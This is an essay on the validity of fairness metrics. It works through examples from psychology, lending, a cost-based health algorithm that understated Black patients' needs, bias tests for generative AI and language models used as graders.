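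Suppose an indicator gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when the dominant party lost the presidency. One critic may say the score is too high by the researchers' own definition of democracy, because the indicator overlooks vote-rigging. Another may object to the definition itself, because it leaves out social and economic equality. Adcock and Collier treat only the objection about vote-rigging as a question of measurement validity. They think definitions should be debated too, but separately.

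Scores can still lead researchers to improve a definition. Some elected governments in Central and South America scored well on measures of democratic procedure although they had little authority over the armed forces. Scholars who favored procedural definitions then added a requirement that an elected government actually have the power to rule.

In the lending example, a systematised concept of fairness might be that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. An auditor can validate a metric against that definition without settling what fairness is. The lender still cannot define fairness however it likes. Adcock and Collier point out that a concept's accepted meanings limit the definitions people can plausibly adopt, but those meanings are not enough to choose between the narrow, middle and broad views of equality of opportunity.

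### A network of expectations

If nobody can observe a concept, researchers cannot check a measure of it against the right answer. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed checking whether the measure fits a pattern of expected findings. In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might just as well measure academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Of the two explanations, only anxiety would account for this pattern.

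Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relations a nomological network. When an expected relation does not appear, the researcher cannot tell from that alone whether the test, the other measure or the theory is at fault. The method also requires people to share the theory. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on others and a colleague includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the colleague that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first psychologist that it does not.

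Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validation, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Seven kinds of validity and one metric

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas to computer science. It begins with reliability, or whether a measure gives similar results when the thing it measures has not changed. A respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical model of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next, though he is unlikely to have improved that much.

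They then list seven kinds of construct validity. All seven can be applied to the lender's true positive rates, which are 0.80 in both groups. The concept these rates are meant to measure is again that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

A measure has **face validity** if it looks plausible. This one does, because someone who would repay a loan but is refused one has an obvious complaint. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) treats face validity as a very weak requirement: failing it counts against a measure, but passing it does not show that the measure is valid.

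**Content validity** is whether the measure covers the whole concept and nothing else. Suppose the lender records a default in group B after one missed payment but gives people in A three months to catch up. If people in B also had three months, ten more of them would have repaid, of whom the lender approved two. The true positive rate in B would then be 18/30, or 0.60, instead of the 16/20, or 0.80, in the lender's records. The formula also counts all refusals equally, whether the applicant misses out on a holiday or a home. And it relies on knowing who belongs to B, so an auditor who guesses people's ethnicity from their surnames adds another source of error.

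A measure has **convergent validity** if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. An investigator might send the lender pairs of testers from A and B with identical finances. If the lender refused the testers from B more often, the auditor would have to explain why the true positive rates showed no gap. But agreement is reassuring only if the other measure is sound. Two metrics that use the same repayment records will share any faults in those records. Similarly, COMPAS would probably agree with other tools that treat arrests as a record of crime.

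**Discriminant validity** is whether a measure avoids picking up something other than its target. Psychologists have had trouble with tests of social intelligence because the scores correlate highly with measures of mental alertness. True positive rates have a similar weakness, since they also depend on how far each group's applicants are from the threshold, which is why the lender with a single threshold had a 12-point gap.

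**Predictive validity** is whether the measure predicts related things that are not in its formula. For example, lenders with larger gaps should lose more discrimination cases. **Hypothesis validity** is whether the measure supports substantial theories about the concept, such as the idea that gaps are wider where loan officers have more discretion. Jacobs and Wallach admit that the two are not always clearly distinct.

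**Consequential validity** concerns the consequences of using a measure. A lender can equalise its true positive rates by tossing a coin to decide which good customers in group A get loans. That is a bad consequence, but not everyone would call it a fault in the measure.

Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree and needs argument, so an auditor cannot validate a metric just by checking off their seven kinds of validity. The metric does well on some kinds and badly on others, and how much each failure matters depends on what she wants to use it for.

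### When cost stood in for illness

The best-known example of a faulty proxy in this field comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs more attention from nurses and doctors. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one widely used algorithm gave patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's medical costs in the next year, and the hospital treated high predicted costs as a sign of great need.

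The main sample, from 2013 to 2015, consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

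An auditor who tested the scores against costs would have found almost nothing wrong. In the top 5 per cent of risk, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059, so the scores were well calibrated for cost in both groups. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients, so accurate predictions of cost understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference in cost to unequal access to care, and to differences in trust and in how doctors treat their patients.

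To show the size of the problem, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They then trained three algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each one placed at or above the 97th percentile.

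| What the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer predicted a mixture of health and cost instead, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

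The researchers used the same fairness metric, calibration, throughout and found that the scores were calibrated for costs but not for health. More testing against costs would not have revealed the error, so someone had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

Jacobs and Wallach treat the low share of Black patients in the programme, 18 per cent, as a threat to discriminant validity. That share is weak evidence by itself, because only about 12 per cent of the sample was Black. The comparison of illness at equal scores is much stronger evidence.

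The number of chronic conditions is also only an indicator of need. Doctors can record only the conditions they find, so if Black patients see doctors less often, the true gap may be larger than the recorded one. Blood tests and blood pressure readings show a gap in the same direction, which is good evidence of convergent validity, though only tested patients have these results.

Need may not be the right concept either. The hospital wanted to help the patients who would benefit most and assumed that they had the greatest needs, but a patient with one badly managed illness might benefit more than a patient with six that are under control. The programme also aimed to save money, and predicting costs was a reasonable choice for that purpose. The study shows convincingly that cost is a poor measure of need, but it leaves open how far a hospital should allocate care by need.

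### Thermometers and disputed judgements

An auditor can check a fairness metric against people's judgements about which lenders are fair, as one would check a thermometer against other instruments, but people disagree about those judgements. The psychologists who disagreed about aggressiveness could replace that term with "assault" and "hostility" and measure each. Auditors could likewise report two metrics under two names, but a regulator would still have to decide which one to use when requiring a lender to change.

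Jacobs and Wallach conclude that most disputes about fairness metrics are really disputes about values. In the COMPAS case, one side wanted a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, and the other wanted the burden of errors to be comparable. They say that conducting this argument in mathematics hides it from the people the decision affects. They are right about the main disagreement, but COMPAS also had a measurement problem. Both sides relied on arrests, which include false arrests and miss crimes that the police never discover, so agreeing on values would not have corrected the data.

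The philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claim" for an empirical claim about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. She writes mainly about well-being, where the claim that unemployment makes people worse off depends partly on data and partly on a view of what makes a life go well. She accepts mixed claims in science, but argues that scientists should uncover the value judgements in their measures, check whether their conclusions survive under other judgements that people hold, and consult the people concerned about any remaining disagreement.

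One example is the claim that better data made a lender fairer. With too little data on group B, the lender approved only 8 of the 20 people there who would repay, and 8 of the 80 who would default. Suppose it collects better records and then approves 16 of the 20 and 4 of the 80, while its decisions in group A stay the same.

| Gap between A and B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34 points | 30 points |
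| True positive rate | 40 points | 0 |
| Positive predictive value | 30 points | 0 |
| False positive rate | 10 points | 15 points |

People who disagree about whether ability to repay or group membership alone should matter can still agree that the first three gaps have narrowed. Only someone who insists on equal false positive rates has a reason to object. The lender could then ask applicants in B whether they mind that it makes fewer loans to people who would default. If defaults ruin borrowers, most of them probably don't mind. Alexandrova's procedure will not always work so well, but here people can accept the claim with far less agreement about fairness than seemed necessary.

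### Starting from imperfect standards

A sceptic may say that validating a fairness metric is circular. An auditor needs cases that she knows to be fair or unfair, and she needs a reliable way of judging fairness to identify them.

The first people to use thermometers had a similar problem. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, the idea of temperature arose because some things feel hotter than others. People accepted the mercury column because its expansion roughly matched what they felt. They then found that different observers agreed on its readings and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. By then, people would trust the thermometer over their own sense of touch when the two differed. The philosopher Hasok Chang, who has studied this history, calls the process epistemic iteration. People begin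 with a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original.

Cronbach and Meehl describe how psychologists tested a scale of attitudes towards the church by comparing churchgoers with other people. Going to church does not define the attitude, but equal scores from the two groups would have cast doubt on the scale. An auditor could start in a similar way, by comparing lenders that have admitted to discrimination with lenders that nobody has accused. If both did equally well on a metric, using it would need a very strong justification. The auditor could also discard any metric that rates a lender as fair when it refuses everyone in B out of spite, since people with quite different theories of fairness condemn that lender.

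Circularity is not a good reason to abandon validation, because the same objection would apply to thermometers. But much of the progress with temperature came from regularities that did not depend on anyone's opinions, such as steady melting points. Judgements about fairness have no obvious equivalent. If people come to agree in their judgements, they may have learned from each other's arguments, or they may have become used to the metric.

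Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. But in 1955, Cronbach and Meehl wrote that if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained of his stupidity, psychologists would trust the test and look for whatever had distorted the teachers' opinion. This may be progress, as it was with thermometers. It may also mean that the kind of judgement that once justified the test can no longer count as evidence against it. In the same way, a lender could cite equal true positive rates to dismiss complaints from group B, even if similar complaints were the reason for adopting that metric.

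### Do consequences affect validity?

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that the consequences of using a measure are part of its validity. Jacobs and Wallach agree, partly because measures change how people understand the concept being measured. American school districts have used models that estimate teaching effectiveness from pupils' test scores to decide which teachers keep their jobs. Some schools manipulated their scores, and teachers taught to the test. Over time, people may come to think that good teaching is whatever raises test scores.

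Critics such as the educational researcher James Popham accept that consequences matter but do not want to count them as part of validity. They see whether a measure is accurate and whether people should use it as separate questions. One of Jacobs and Wallach's own examples supports the critics. A designer who uses someone's standing height to decide how high to put a kitchen worktop may make it inaccessible if that person uses a wheelchair. The measurement may be accurate, but using it for this purpose is a mistake.

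In other cases, a bad consequence reveals an error in the measure. Britain's Universal Credit system calculated people's monthly income by adding up the wages they received over a fixed period. Someone who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on March 30 and April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. A reasonable compromise is to treat bad consequences as a reason to look for such errors, without assuming that every harmful use makes a measure invalid.

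This compromise is harder to apply to fairness, which is about how people treat each other. When the lender tosses a coin for its good customers in A, the true positive rates accurately show that good customers in both groups have the same chance of a loan. People who define fair lending as equal chances will say that the lender has misused a valid metric, while those who think it also rules out pointless refusals will say that the metric leaves out part of the concept.

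*Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, extends consequential validity to the process of measurement. If researchers define a concept without consulting the groups it concerns, members of those groups may feel excluded, even if the researchers ask for their views on the finished measure. That is a good reason to consult them early, but their feeling excluded does not make the measure inaccurate.

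### Bias tests for generative AI

Systems that generate text and images are harder to assess than lenders because there is often no recorded outcome, such as repayment, to compare their output with. Truong and colleagues cite a survey that found 15 metrics of unfairness for generated content alone. Some count how often neutral words like "engineer" occur with "he" or "she". Others change "she" to "he" in a prompt and compare the results, or search the output for derogatory words.

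Truong and colleagues also cite studies in which metrics for the same bias gave contradictory results. Sometimes the cause is a badly made test. Researchers have found typos, missing words and meaningless comparisons between groups in widely used benchmarks. Measures of toxic language that ignored dialect flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other speech.

Two well-made tests of bias can give conflicting results. Suppose 80 per cent of a country's engineers are men, and a model calls engineers "he" 80 per cent of the time. A test that compares the model with the workforce shows no bias. A test that compares it with an even split between "he" and "she" shows that it uses "he" 30 percentage points too often. The tests define bias differently, so better proofreading would not make the results agree.

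Truong and colleagues think that developers too often go straight from a vague concept to a metric, and propose that they first define unfairness using fair equality of chances. This works well if the model drafts reference letters. The benefit is a strong letter, and an engineer's record may justify a difference in letters but her sex may not. An auditor can therefore test the model by submitting identical records under men's and women's names. The approach is less helpful if the model writes short stories, because people would first have to decide whether the pronouns it gives its characters harm readers, girls choosing a career, or nobody.

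Few researchers go through the full list of kinds of validity when they check a bias test. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which proposes a measure of gender bias in search rankings, is an exception, though it sets aside face validity as too subjective and could not properly assess predictive validity without a user study. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (2023), an analysis of bias tests for language models, adds ecological validity, or how well a test's results carry over to the real world. For example, a model may complete test sentences without stereotypes and still write weaker recommendation letters for women.

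### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly ask language models to grade the output of other models, including for safety. They usually defend this by showing that the grades correlate with human ratings, an appeal to convergent validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) objects that the human ratings may not be valid either. In one popular benchmark, people rated the fluency of summaries from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Researchers who tested language models on it changed the definition of fluency or left it out, used scales from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and showed the models one or two summaries at a time. A correlation between such different ratings is hard to interpret.

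Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that models confuse fluency with relevance and follow their own interpretation of the instructions. Newer models may make these errors less often. The objection to the human ratings would remain, because it does not depend on how capable the models are.

Agreement between raters can also be misleading. If two raters label answers at random, each calling 90 per cent of them harmless, they will agree 82 per cent of the time. Statisticians therefore use measures of agreement that correct for chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no such measure. Caban chose the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

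Even perfect agreement among raters does not show that they are measuring the right thing. On one benchmark that Caban discusses, agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline booking tasks. On its retail tasks, success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulated customers were also a poorer guide to how agents served speakers of African American Vernacular English. Perfect agreement among judges would not have corrected these problems.

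Caban suggests multiplying the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the judges. If these are 70, 80 and 75 per cent, the overall validity is 42 per cent. The warning that errors accumulate is useful, but Caban calls the formula a heuristic, and it is unclear what would make a set of tasks exactly 70 per cent valid.

### When measures become cheap

Researchers once had to accept whatever measure they could afford. Dell and Rambachan write in *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) that AI now lets economists produce many plausible measures of the same concept, which may support different conclusions. They compare this with the 1990s, when personal computers made it easy to run thousands of statistical models and economists had to find better reasons for choosing one.

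Some errors in cheap measures are fairly easy to correct. Suppose an auditor asks a language model to find condescending passages in 100,000 refusal letters sent to two groups, A and B, and it flags 12 per cent of the letters to each group. People then read a random sample and find that the model's figure is 1 percentage point too high for A and 5 points too low for B. The corrected figures are 11 and 17 per cent, so there is a gap between the groups. The auditor does not need to know why the model made these mistakes, as long as the sample is random and large enough.

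The sample shows how well the model applied the auditor's definition of condescension, but not whether that definition is good. Another definition might count only letters that lecture applicants about saving, and show no gap. AI can help here too, by making it easier to test each definition against a network of expectations, such as whether people who receive the flagged letters complain more often. But Dell and Rambachan maintain that AI cannot determine which definition answers the researchers' question. A more capable model might produce better arguments for one definition, but those arguments would still have to persuade the applicants and the lender.
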